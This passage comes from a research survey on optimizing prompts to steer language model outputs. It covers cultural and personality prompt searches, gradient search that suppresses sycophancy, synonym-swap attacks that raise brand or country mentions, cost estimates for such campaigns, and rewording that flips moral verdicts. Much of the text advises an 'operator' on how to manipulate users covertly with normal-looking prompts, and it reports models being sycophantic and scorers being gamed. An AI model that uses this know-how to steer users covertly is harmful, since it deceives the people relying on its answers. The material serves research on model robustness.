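| No country named | 2.22 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 3.15 |
| Hand-written line | 0.97 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| MIPROv2, small proposer (Llama 3.2 1B) | 1.50 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| MIPROv2, large proposer (GPT-OSS 120B) | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.36 |

With the large proposer, MIPROv2 beat the hand-written line on four of the five models. With the small proposer, it clearly did so only on Llama 4. COPRO beat the hand-written line only on Llama 4, even with the large proposer. Because the test countries weren't used in the optimization, selection error can't explain the gains.

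Of the published searches, this one comes closest to a successful automated search for a set of opinions, but its prompts had to identify the country, so it was far from a search for a neutral wording. The measure is also coarse, because two quite different sets of ten answers can produce the same point on the map. Eren and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee culturally appropriate behavior in longer texts. Some optimizers also improved the average while making results worse for particular countries or regions.

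Personality traits have been a popular target too. *Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie and colleagues, 2025) searched for character descriptions that would make a model show one of five traits, such as openness or neuroticism. In each round, the optimizer received the best prompts so far with their scores and wrote eight new ones, for a total of 120 to 200 prompts per trait. Each test question described a situation and offered four responses, two of them typical of people with the trait. An answer counted only if the model also chose a trait-typical response to a paraphrase of the question.

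On 800 questions per trait that the search hadn't used, the neuroticism score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.163 with no prompt to 0.870 with the optimized prompt. A description taken from a standard psychological inventory reached only 0.434. For conscientiousness and agreeableness, the same kind of description came within 0.003 of the optimized prompt. The optimized prompts were readable first-person stories. One for openness described a summer in an Indian village where the narrator leads a mural project. Scores for some traits rose steadily during the search, so an operator who wanted a mild effect could stop early.

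### Evolving prompts with access to the model's internals

In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used white-box access to search for prompts that suppress sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has stated), false answers, and a preference for short-term rewards. Sycophancy is the closest of these to a stance, because it leads a model to take whichever side the user has taken.

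Their scorer looks inside the model and doesn't need a finished answer. For each tendency, they averaged the model's internal activations on examples that show it and on examples that don't, and took the difference as a direction $v$. One of their two methods, RESGA, uses this difference directly. The other, SAEGA, builds the direction from the 20 most relevant features that a sparse autoencoder finds (a network that breaks activations down into parts that are easier to interpret). For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, both methods maximize

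$$L_\lambda(t) = -\frac{\langle e(t), v\rangle}{\lVert e(t)\rVert} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log \Pr[t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i}]$$

where $e(t)$ is the activation at the last token. The first term rewards prompts whose activation points away from the tendency. The second rewards text that the model itself finds probable, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

The search keeps 100 prompts of eight tokens, each with its own value of $\lambda$. In every round, it replaces tokens much as greedy coordinate gradient search does and keeps the best prompt for each $\lambda$. Occasionally, it saves one good prompt and restarts the others to avoid getting stuck. After 1,000 rounds, it has tried on the order of 100,000 prompts, compared with at most 200 per trait in Dai and colleagues' search.

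Saini and colleagues report that the average error rate on the sycophancy test for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 79.24 to 49.90 percent. A rate of 50 percent means that the model sides with the user as often as against. On Gemma 3 4B, the rate fell from 82.00 percent to only 62.65 percent with RESGA and 70.70 percent with SAEGA. The researchers used validation data both to choose among the evolved prompts and to report results, so the figures may include some selection error.

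Access to the models' internals gave only a small advantage overall. Saini and colleagues also tested ProTeGi, an optimizer in which GPT-4o writes a critique of the current prompt and then revises it. Across the three tendencies and three models, the average error was 62.4 percent without a prompt, 55.5 percent with a hand-written one, 47.4 percent with ProTeGi and 45.8 percent with RESGA. An operator who can only send text to a model could therefore get most of the improvement.

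The reward for probable text didn't make the prompts readable. Many of the strongest were fragments in several languages, and one of the clearer ones for sycophancy began "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher". Starting the search from a sensible sentence made the results more readable. One search began with "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully", which had an error rate of 71.15 percent, and produced "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which had a rate of 51.72 percent. A reader might take the new prompt for a badly edited instruction, but it also explicitly states the behavior the researchers wanted.

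### Why the results differ

Rakshit and colleagues used the same optimizer as Eren and colleagues and got a much worse result, and the scorer is one likely reason. Eren and colleagues computed a distance from ten multiple-choice answers, so the same answers always got the same score. Rakshit and colleagues used models to identify values in free text. Those models agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while two human annotators reached about 0.81. The optimizer was therefore learning partly from the models' mistakes.

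Other scorers consistently reward the wrong behavior, which is worse than noise because a longer search makes the optimizer better at exploiting the error. In the sycophancy test, the answer that agreed with the user was often labeled "(A)". Saini and colleagues found that some evolved prompts worked by putting the letter "b" into the text, which made the model more likely to answer "B" whatever the question was. This is hard to notice with a 50 percent goal because, if the labels were balanced, a model that always answered "B" would hit the goal exactly, whatever the user's opinion was. An operator can guard against this by shuffling the labels and having people read a sample of the answers. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) kept the optimizer and data fixed and found that changing only the quality rating can reverse an outcome.

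A strong starting prompt leaves less to gain. Rakshit and colleagues began with detailed instructions that defined all ten values, while Eren and colleagues used a single short line as their baseline. On Llama 3.3, where that line already worked well, optimization made the results worse. The starting prompt also affects which wordings a search will reach. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models about survey values in several ways. They told the model where the user came from, had it play a person from that country, or asked it to predict how people there would answer. On three of the four models, asking for a prediction moved the answers most strongly toward the country's real ones. An optimizer that starts from a role-play prompt and makes small edits might never try asking for a prediction.

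How an operator uses the search budget matters more than its size. Rakshit and colleagues' 12 trials were too few and too noisy to rank similar prompts, but Dai and colleagues got a large effect with no more than 200 prompts. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) notes that adding validation to a search can use many tokens. A better proposer may be a more efficient way to improve results, judging by how much Eren and colleagues gained by switching from a 1-billion to a 120-billion-parameter proposer. Operators in late 2026 can use far stronger proposers than the larger of those two.

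Models also differ in how much they need an optimized prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, Dai and colleagues' one-line prompt asking for a very neurotic assistant scored 0.973, about the same as the optimized stories. One-line prompts also did about as well as optimized prompts on three other traits. The exception was openness, where the best one-line prompt scored 0.559 and an optimized prompt scored 0.895. If a large model readily adopts a trait when asked, an optimizer is mainly useful to an operator who doesn't want to ask openly. None of these searches tested that case.

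Some models rarely change their stance, whatever the prompt. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* reports that putting a brief opposing argument before the question changed a model's stance in 45 cases across nine models. One model accounted for 14 of those cases and another for only one, so a prompt search that succeeds easily on the first could find almost nothing on the second.

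## Synonym swaps that favor a chosen party, person, country or brand

Most searches for a moral profile or personality trait allow the prompt to state the target openly. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin and colleagues instead require the prompt to look like an ordinary question. Their program replaces a few words of a question with synonyms and searches for the version most likely to make the answer mention a chosen brand, country or person. This is a full automated search, but it targets only the mention of a name rather than a stance.

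### A supplier of prompts

The operator in this study writes prompts for other people to use. Many chatbots suggest questions for users to click, and companies such as PromptPerfect rewrite users' prompts. People also share prompts on forums such as Reddit. A company whose chatbot runs on another firm's model can't retrain that model, but it can choose which questions to suggest. Lin and colleagues name the grocery service Instacart as an example of such a company, without implying that it manipulates anyone.

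The user sends the prompt and reads the reply, so both have to look normal. As in advertising, the operator succeeds if the target's name comes up more often than it otherwise would, even if it doesn't become the model's top choice. Neither the question nor the answer contains anything harmful, so a filter for dangerous requests would have no basis for blocking them.

### How the program chooses the words

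The dictionary for shopping questions has 94 words in 36 groups of synonyms. The one for societal questions has 38 words in 11 groups, such as "global" and "international" or "influence" and "impact". The program can replace a word with any other member of its group, so the number of possible versions is the product of the number of options for each word. A question with five words that have four options each, one word with three and one with two would have $4^5 \times 3 \times 2 = 6{,}144$ versions, the same number as one of Lin and colleagues' prompts.

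To choose among them, the program computes the negative log probability that the reply opens with one of the target words. Some names take several tokens, so the probability of the target set $T$ under prompt $p$ is

$$\Pr[T \mid p] = \sum_{t \in T} \prod_{j=1}^{|t|} \Pr[t_j \mid p,\, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}]$$

as long as no name in the set is the beginning of another. "Trader Joes" contributes much only if "Trader" is a likely first word and "Joes" is likely to follow it. Unlike greedy coordinate gradient search, the program needs no gradients.

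The program keeps the version with the lowest loss, without checking any full replies. This is fast, but chat models often begin with an introductory phrase before giving a name. The program then compares very small probabilities, and a version that makes "Samsung" slightly more likely as the first word may not make it more likely to appear in the second sentence. Lin and colleagues found that the chosen prompts did produce more mentions on average within the first 64 tokens, but the gain was small.

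The same program can make a name come up less often by keeping the version with the highest loss. For brands that appeared in at least 5 percent of replies, this lowered mentions by 0.19 to 3.10 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The largest drop was 98.2 points. An operator might want this for questions with an unflattering answer, such as which country has the worst record on women's rights.

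### Typical gains and extreme ones

Lin and colleagues used 77 product categories and 11 societal topics, including who won the space race and which US president was the most influential. They had ChatGPT rephrase a basic question about each and checked the results by hand, which gave them 524 base prompts, 75 of them on societal topics. They then ran the synonym search on each prompt with each of its possible targets, which produced 1,809 altered prompts about brands and 398 about societal topics for each model.

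The six models were small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Lin and colleagues collected 1,000 replies to each prompt, so the standard error of a measured rate is at most 1.6 points. The table shows the results in percentage points, and each range covers the averages for different models. The societal average for synonym swaps includes all six models, while the other averages include only the four Llama and Gemma models.

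| What changed | Societal topics, average | Brands, average | Largest in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (gain over the base prompt) | 0.26 to 1.68 | 0.70 to 1.07 | 78.3 |
| Whole paraphrase (gap between the highest and lowest version) | 11.0 to 23.1 | 7.4 to 18.6 | 100 |

The synonym averages exclude targets that the model either never mentioned or mentioned more than half the time in reply to the base prompt. Even so, the typical gain is tiny. The lowest societal average may not differ from zero. If the individual gains have a standard deviation of only 5 points, an average over all 398 prompts has a standard error of 0.25 points, about as large as the lowest average.

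Sampling noise at 1,000 replies is far too small to explain the 78.3-point gain, so the gain is real for the prompt that produced it. But it is the best of thousands of results, and an operator with a particular question and target can't expect anything like it. A company that could promote any of several products, or suggest any of several questions, would do much better than that operator. Its gain would be closer to the best in each product category, which *Sales Whisperer*, the 2024 version of the study, reports as averaging 24.8 points on Gemma and 8.3 to 11.2 points on the three Llama models.

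Some of the successful swaps look harmless. One prompt asked Gemma for guidance on choosing the "best" TV and asked whether it could "recommend" one and share "additional" details. Gemma mentioned Samsung in 31.1 percent of its replies. When those three words were changed to "ultimate", "suggest" and "extra", it mentioned Samsung in 83.9 percent. Replacing more words didn't reliably help, and the best prompts on each model weren't always the ones with the most changes.

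Lin and colleagues suspect that some words lead models to mention a name because the two often appear together in the training text. When a question about streaming services contained the word "reliable", models almost always recommended Netflix, which people often describe that way online. For many other successful swaps, they couldn't find such a word. An operator therefore has no simple rule for writing these prompts by hand and has to search for them.

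Paraphrases appear far more powerful in the table partly because its two rows don't measure quite the same thing. The gap between the best and worst of about seven paraphrases is larger than the gain an operator would get by starting from an average one. Noise also widens the gap slightly. If seven paraphrases had the same true mention rate of 50 percent, their highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 4 points on average, and by less at lower true rates.

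A bigger problem is that many of the paraphrases change the request. When asked for an email provider with end-to-end encryption, which Gmail isn't known for, Mistral never mentioned Google. When asked for one with accessibility and customization, it mentioned Google 95.5 percent of the time. A good human adviser might also have given two different answers. In another pair, Gemma's mentions of Instant Pot rose from 0 to 100 percent when the question included cooking presets and a digital display, which are typical features of that brand.

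On societal topics, the largest gap between two paraphrases was 99.8 points. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from sensitivity to wording and how much from a change in what was asked. Any operator who searches over paraphrases will face the same ambiguity and may benefit from it. An operator can easily get the target named by adding a criterion that only the target meets, and readers may not notice that the criterion determined the answer.

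### Whether people notice

A prompt supplier also needs users to accept the altered prompt and pay attention to the name. Lin and colleagues tested this with 845 people in the United States. They used only brands because they thought the societal topics might upset participants. They chose six pairs of prompts with especially large gains, each for a different product. Each participant imagined shopping for one product, read either the original or the altered prompt, and saw one full reply from Gemma or Llama 3.

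Participants rated how clear the prompt was, how likely they were to use it, whether it seemed biased toward a brand and whether anything stood out. They answered similar questions about the reply. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the two groups' answers were close enough to pass a test for equivalence. The test probably allowed differences of up to about half a standard deviation, so passing it doesn't rule out small effects. In several of the other comparisons, participants liked the altered version better.

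The most obvious failure was the altered question about game consoles, which participants rated 0.8 points less clear on a seven-point scale. One of the winning console prompts for Llama 3 changed "diverse gaming options" to "dissimilar gaming options", which a careful reader might well find odd. Participants didn't see the two versions side by side, and real users wouldn't either.

Participants then reported which brand they would pick, which brands the reply recommended and which one was its top recommendation. The table shows the percentage-point increase in how often participants named the target brand after the altered prompt. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

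| Product | Would pick it | Recalled it as recommended | Recalled it as the top recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 32.1* | 46.2* | 47.6* |
| Internet provider | 15.2 | 31.9* | 16.4 |
| Parcel delivery | 30.8* | 35.8* | 30.6* |
| Game console | 11.2* | 46.5* | 1.4 |
| Investment platform | 26.1* | 20.4* | 28.8* |
| Laptop | 1.8 | 12.9 | −1.3 |

These effects are large for a change of a few words, but they come from some of the strongest prompts the search found, and the purchase was imaginary. The study has no data on people who already support a party or admire a president, who would probably be harder to sway than people with no strong feelings about parcel delivery.

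### From a mention to an endorsement

The console result in the table shows that mention counts alone can mislead. After the altered prompt, 64.8 percent of participants recalled the target as one of the recommended consoles, up from 18.3 percent, but only 1.4 percent recalled it as the top recommendation, up from zero. The search had put the name into many more replies, but the top recommendation was still a different console.

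Lin and colleagues count any reply that contains a target word as a success. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) uses a similar definition that explicitly includes neutral listings, negative remarks, comparisons and even names inside web addresses. According to the paper, measuring recommendation or sentiment would take a separate test. The difference between mentioning and favoring is more serious for political questions. A reply to "Which party has the best plan for housing?" could name a party to criticize its plan, and an answer about the space race will usually mention both the United States and the Soviet Union, whichever it declares the winner.

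Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, measured how much a model's answers can differ between naming a brand and recommending one. He asked 102 models about 42 kinds of brands. Three separate prompts asked the model to name, choose or recommend a brand, answering with only the name. In a fourth version, the model first gave recommendations freely and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

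| What the model had to do | Share of answers that matched its usual answer to "name" | Categories, out of 42, in which the most common answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Pick one after recommending several | 31% | 26 |

The models most often said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but they recommended Brooks. For browsers, they named Chrome but recommended Firefox. In the two-step version, the brand that a model would normally name was on its list of recommendations 83 percent of the time, but the model picked it only 31 percent of the time. When the brand was on the list, the model picked it 37 percent of the time. A random draw from the same lists would have picked it 30 percent of the time, so getting a name onto a list does little to make it the final choice.

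The result also affects which words count as synonyms. Lin and colleagues' dictionary treats "select" and "choose" as interchangeable, which seems reasonable, but Parikh's models gave different answers to "name" and "choose", which many people would also accept as equivalent in a short question. An operator who wants an endorsement should keep a verb used to request one, since a search that can replace it may turn a request for advice into a request for a well-known name.

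Parikh's work suggests a better scorer as well. In one experiment, he showed open models a short list of brands, started the reply with the words "I'd pick" and read the probability of each brand as the continuation. An operator could use the same opening in a synonym search:

$$\ell_{\text{pick}}(p) = -\log \Pr[\,T \mid p + \text{“I'd pick”}\,]$$

Starting the model's reply puts the target name at the point where the model commits to a choice, so a passing mention no longer counts. For a political question, the opening could be "The party with the better plan is". This still takes only one short call per version. But users don't start the model's replies, and a model that would normally decline to choose might give a name only because the opening forces it to, so the operator would still have to check full replies. Parikh found that probabilities and sampled answers mostly agreed, but for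 one model they indicated different stages of training at which its picks changed.

Parikh also followed three open models through training and found that their picks moved toward the generally recommended brand mainly during preference optimization, the stage at which a model learns which of two answers people or other models rate higher. This stage raised the probability of the recommended brand by 11 to 24 points, although its training data contained almost no brands. Two of the six models in Lin and colleagues' study, Llama 2 and one version of Llama 3, had only been through the earlier stage of learning to predict text, so their results may be a poor guide to what a finished chatbot recommends.

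When a question allows only one answer, naming someone can express an opinion. For example, if a user asks which president was the most influential and the model replies with one name, that name is its opinion. Lin and colleagues' long prompts invite an explanation and often several candidates, so in many of their successes the name is not an opinion. Their success rate could measure how often the search produces an opinion only if they required a one-name answer or used a judge that reads the whole reply.

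### Commercial models

A company that wants to influence a closed model's answers may not be able to read the model's output probabilities. It can run the search on an open model instead and hope that the best prompt also works on the closed one. Lin and colleagues tried this with two versions of GPT-3.5, using the brand prompts that had gained the most on four open models.

The relative gains from synonym swaps on Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were strongly correlated, at 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For most other pairs of models, the correlation was below 0.4. Changing "superior investment platform" to "premier investment platform" raised mentions of Fidelity from 48.9 to 79.3 percent on Llama 3 and from 21.9 to 56.7 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemma's gains correlated only weakly with those of GPT-3.5 overall, but replacing "ultimate" with "premier" in a question about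 gas stations still raised mentions of Shell from 10.3 to 57.4 percent on Gemma and from 41.7 to 90.1 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The high correlation deserves some caution because it uses relative gains, so a few rarely mentioned brands could dominate the result. A rise from 0.1 to 1 percent is a relative gain of 900 percent, while a rise from 40 to 80 percent is a gain of only 100 percent. An operator would learn more from testing a few promising prompts directly on the closed model, which requires only an account.

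GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the synonym search on a current commercial model. Newer studies of brand recommendations disagree about how much wording matters in today's assistants. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared the sets of brands that assistants recommended for different phrasings of the same need. It measured overlap as the share of all brands in either set that appeared in both, so two lists of five brands with two in common overlap by 25 percent. Sets from paraphrased prompts overlapped by 14 to 29 percent, compared with 50 to 61 percent for repeats of an identical prompt.

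The comparison with repeated prompts separates the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. But some of the paraphrases changed the request, as when "best CRM" (software for managing customer relations) became "best CRM for a SaaS startup". The researchers also work at a marketing firm, so they have a commercial interest in how companies measure their visibility. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found much more stable answers. For GPT, the overlap between paraphrases was often above 60 or even 70 percent, as high as Jack and colleagues found for identical prompts. The two studies used different questions at different times, and it isn't clear which is closer to what a typical user would see.

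If a change of wording replaces half the brands on a list at random, an operator can test many wordings and keep one that brings up the target, but such a wording may not exist for every target. The type of question has a more predictable effect. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) reports that exploratory questions raised the odds that an assistant named a given brand by 70 percent compared with direct questions, while questions that asked for a comparison lowered them by 27 percent. A brand that appears in 20 percent of answers to direct questions would then appear in about 30 percent of answers to exploratory questions and 15 percent of answers to comparison questions. These changes are much larger than the average gain from synonyms. However, they apply to the sampled brands in general, so an exploratory question would probably help the target's competitors too.

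### What the search costs

Lin and colleagues estimated that producing a synonym-swapped prompt costs between $0.00006 and $0.012, depending on the model, assuming a 400-token prompt, one token of output and December 2024 prices. That estimate covers a single call to the model. The search has to compute the loss of every version, so the prompt with 6,144 versions would cost between $0.37 and $74.

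Their estimate for testing paraphrases, up to $71, is too low for a different reason. It is based on 1,000 replies to each of 4.21 prompts, but 4.21 is the average number of targets per prompt. The calculation should use the average number of paraphrases per topic, which was 6.82 for societal topics. This raises the highest estimate to about $115.

Prices have changed since then. OpenAI's top model costs $10 per million input tokens, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra* page, and $50 per million output tokens, according to its price list. The smaller GPT-6 Sol is listed at $2 and $10. Mistral charges $1.50 and $7.50 for Medium 3.5. Its Small 4 costs $0.15 and $0.60, according to CloudZero, a company that helps businesses track cloud spending. The table applies these prices to both methods, with the same assumptions about length and with seven paraphrases.

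| Model or price level | 6,144 synonym versions, one call each | Seven paraphrases, 1,000 replies each |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price in Lin and colleagues' estimate (2024) | $0.37 | $0.51 |
| Highest price in their estimate (2024) | $74 | $118 |
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.37 | $0.69 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | $3.73 | $7.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $4.98 | $10.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $24.88 | $50.40 |

The synonym figures are probably too high for most searches. Lin and colleagues' example prompts have fewer than 50 words, far below 400 tokens, and many prompts have fewer than 6,144 versions. But a name that takes several tokens can require more than one call per version.

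Astra's synonym figure is hypothetical because the model doesn't provide output probabilities, so an operator would have to count mentions in full replies. Those replies also cost more than the table suggests, because Astra reasons before it answers. If the reasoning and answer together take 500 tokens, testing seven paraphrases costs about $200. Mistral publishes the weights of Medium 3.5, so an operator with suitable hardware can read all of its probabilities.

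With both corrections, testing paraphrases costs at most about twice as much as swapping synonyms on any of these models, for short replies and 1,000 samples per paraphrase. Lin and colleagues had concluded that it was much more expensive. It could easily be cheaper, since 100 replies per paraphrase are enough to find a difference of 20 or 30 points, and a few hundred fresh replies can confirm it. Because the average synonym swap achieved so little, an operator with a small budget would do better to start with paraphrases and then refine the best one with synonyms.

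Whether such a search pays for itself depends on how many people use the prompt. Lin and colleagues compared the cost with that of online advertising, where showing one ad costs at least $0.004. By their estimate, three extra mentions would cover the cost of a synonym-swapped prompt on even the most expensive model. Covering all 6,144 calls would take about 18,500 extra mentions on that model, or about 1,250 at GPT-6 Sol's price. A prompt that raises the mention rate by one point would need 125,000 uses to produce 1,250 extra mentions, while one that raises it by 50 points would need 2,500. A popular chatbot could show a suggested question that often in a short time. The comparison assumes a mention is worth as much as an ad, but a name that comes fourth in a list of recommendations may be worth less.

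## How often rewording flips a moral verdict, and what that gives a searcher

A typical synonym swap changes how often a model mentions a brand by only about one percentage point. Moral verdicts are often easier to change, and several studies from 2026 measure how often rewording flips them. In all of these studies, the researchers counted flips across a fixed set of rewordings instead of running an optimizer. Their results therefore indicate how much scope a search would have to flip verdicts, but not how many it would find a way to flip.

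### Retelling everyday dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) judged each post three times. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each post in eleven ways, and the four models judged each rewritten version once, giving 129,156 judgments. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the majority verdict on the original post. Two people checked 100 rewritten posts and found that all kept the core conflict.

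| Change to the post | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant detail ("The weather that day was unusually warm") | 8.1% |
| Remove a sentence | 7.9% |
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Retell the story in the third person | 27.3% |
| Keep the first person but drop the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Narrator admits a pattern ("This isn't the first time I've reacted this way") | 12.1% |
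| Others blame the narrator | 11.6% |
| Narrator blames themselves | 10.5% |
| Narrator defends themselves | 11.0% |
| Other party has a history of bad behavior | 10.6% |
| Others support the narrator | 9.1% |

The averages are 7.5 percent for the three surface edits, 24.3 percent for the two changes in point of view and 10.8 percent for the six persuasion cues.

Some of these verdicts would have changed without any edit. When the models judged the same post three times, at least one verdict differed in 3.9 percent of cases for GPT-4.1 and 13.4 percent for DeepSeek. The researchers treat these rates as a noise floor and conclude that flip rates from surface edits mostly fall within it. But a flip is measured by comparing two verdicts, and three verdicts have more chances to differ. The four models' average of 8.3 percent over three runs corresponds to roughly 3 to 6 percent for a single rerun,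 so surface edits probably have a small effect of their own.

Each cue was meant to push the verdict one way. The cues against the narrator worked, and the strongest, a report that other people blamed them, shifted verdicts by 4.3 percentage points. When narrators defended themselves, the share of verdicts blaming them rose by 1.9 points instead of falling. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. When he wrote "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. Mentioning the other party's past bad behavior was the most effective way to clear the narrator.

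Many flips don't help an operator with a target verdict. Only 58 percent of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, while the rest moved between, for example, blaming the narrator and blaming everyone. On average, a rewording therefore reverses the blame only about 7 percent of the time. This rate varies widely between models. GPT-4.1 and Qwen flipped on about 12 and 13 percent of the rewritten posts, but 28 percent of GPT-4.1's flips reversed the blame, compared with 78 percent of Qwen's. One rewording therefore has about a 3 percent chance of reversing the blame on GPT-4.1 and a 10 percent chance on Qwen.

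### Changing how the model has to answer

An operator can also leave the story alone and change the instructions. The researchers compared three formats on 1,200 original and rewritten posts. In the first, the model gives a verdict and then explains it, and in the second it explains first. The third moves the same instructions into the system prompt. Two of these formats gave the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time. On unedited posts, the third format changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 percent of Claude's.

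In a fourth version, the models received the story with no instructions, and another model classified their free-form replies. This changed 55 percent of verdicts on unedited posts. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 percent to 9.2 percent, and 21 percent of replies gave no verdict. An operator could therefore ask for a verdict first if they want the narrator blamed, or send only the story if they want the narrator cleared.

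Two features of this test make the format effects look larger than they are. The researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, but in the full collection the other party is at fault in more than half the verdicts, and those verdicts are the hardest to flip. Free-form replies are also hard to classify, and two people sorting a sample into the five verdicts agreed only 66.1 percent of the time.

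### Negation, answer options and social pressure

Asking whether someone should do something raises the same question as asking whether they should not, so a model should judge the act the same way in both cases. Elkins and Chun tested this with 14 dilemmas and 16 models. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposed decision. Agreeing that he should rob the store counted as endorsing the robbery, and so did disagreeing that he should not.

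| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not rob the store | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| He should save his daughter even if he must rob the store | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| He should not save his daughter if he must rob the store | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models mostly disagreed with both the "should" and "should not" wordings, which makes them appear to reverse their view under negation. Averaged over all 14 dilemmas, they agreed with "should" 24 percent of the time and with "should not" 23 percent of the time.

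People who coded a sample of the replies found that 38 percent of the apparent endorsements weren't genuine. By their coding, support across all models was 34 percent for "should", 26 percent for "should not" and 42 percent for the last proposal. In 13 percent of the sampled replies, the model's reasoning contradicted its stated decision. An operator who publishes only the word "disagree" could exploit this, but anyone who read the whole reply would notice the contradiction.

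In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 23 models with the same four kinds of proposal. For each model and dilemma, they measured the gap between the wordings with the highest and lowest endorsement, which is what an operator would gain by choosing the best of the four instead of the worst. The gap averaged 52 percentage points, ranging from 0 for Gemini 3 Flash to 100 for OLMo 3 7B. This average is too high because it relies on the same agree/disagree scoring. With 30 replies per wording, noise alone can also produce an average gap of up to 19 points. The two longer wordings also add a goal and a condition, so the four aren't all equivalent.

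The answer options can themselves affect the verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million requests and varied the question, the order of the options and their labels. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no", so an operator could make it more likely to reject an act by asking "Do you approve?" and more likely to accept the same act by asking "Do you oppose?" GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, showed almost no bias between "yes" and "no", but when the options were labeled A and B, it favored whichever one affirmed the question.

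Telling the model what other people think is more conspicuous. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or a majority favored one of two answers, and collected 972,000 responses. On moral questions, strongly worded claims changed 37.1 percent of answers when they contradicted the benchmark's answer and 36.8 percent when they supported it. The models were more selective on factual questions, where the corresponding figures were 31.8 and 40.2 percent.

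Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. But without any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. If the benchmark's answers are unrelated to the models' own, pressure toward them and pressure away from them should change the models' answers about equally often anyway. For an operator, it matters more that both verdicts were about equally easy to get, and that models differed widely in how often they changed their answers. Claims that pointed away from the benchmark's answer changed 13 percent of GPT-4o's moral answers and 68 percent of GPT-4o mini's.

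Morally loaded language can also have a large effect, but the effect may depend on the setup. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models decided which of two patients should get medical resources. With moralized wording, the rate at which GPT-5-mini switched to the other patient rose from 61 to 92 percent when the attribute was race and from 68 to 94 percent when it was wealth. The wording had less effect on three other models. In another comparison, attributes such as race and wealth moved GPT-5-mini's choices by 45 to 81 percentage points when the researchers used paired queries, but by 5 points or less when they used independent ones. An operator who finds a wording in one setup therefore has to retest it in the setup where people will use it.

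### How success grows with the number of tries

A flip rate describes one rewording, while a search tries many. If a rewording flips the verdict on a certain dilemma with chance $q$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one flip in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.10$ for every dilemma, ten tries succeed 65 percent of the time. But dilemmas can have different chances of flipping and still average 10 percent. Suppose 40 percent of dilemmas flip with a chance of 0.25 on each try and the rest never do. The average is still 10 percent, but ten tries now succeed on only 38 percent of dilemmas, and more tries can't raise that above 40 percent. In the last column of the table, each dilemma's chance is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 1.8. The average is again 10 percent, but nearly half the dilemmas have a chance below 1 percent.

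| Rewordings tried | Every dilemma has a 0.10 chance | 40% have a 0.25 chance, the rest have none | Chances vary, many near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 34% |
| 20 | 88% | 40% | 42% |
| 50 | over 99% | 40% | 51% |

The Reddit data rule out the first of these columns. Each post had twelve chances to flip, one for each of three surface edits on each of four models. If every chance had been an independent 7.5 percent, 39 percent of posts would have had no flips under these edits, but 59 percent had none. The researchers also report that 37.9 percent of posts did not flip under the surface edits but did when the point of view changed, which apparently leaves about 21 percent that never flipped in 20 judgments. Independent flips would have left about 4 percent.

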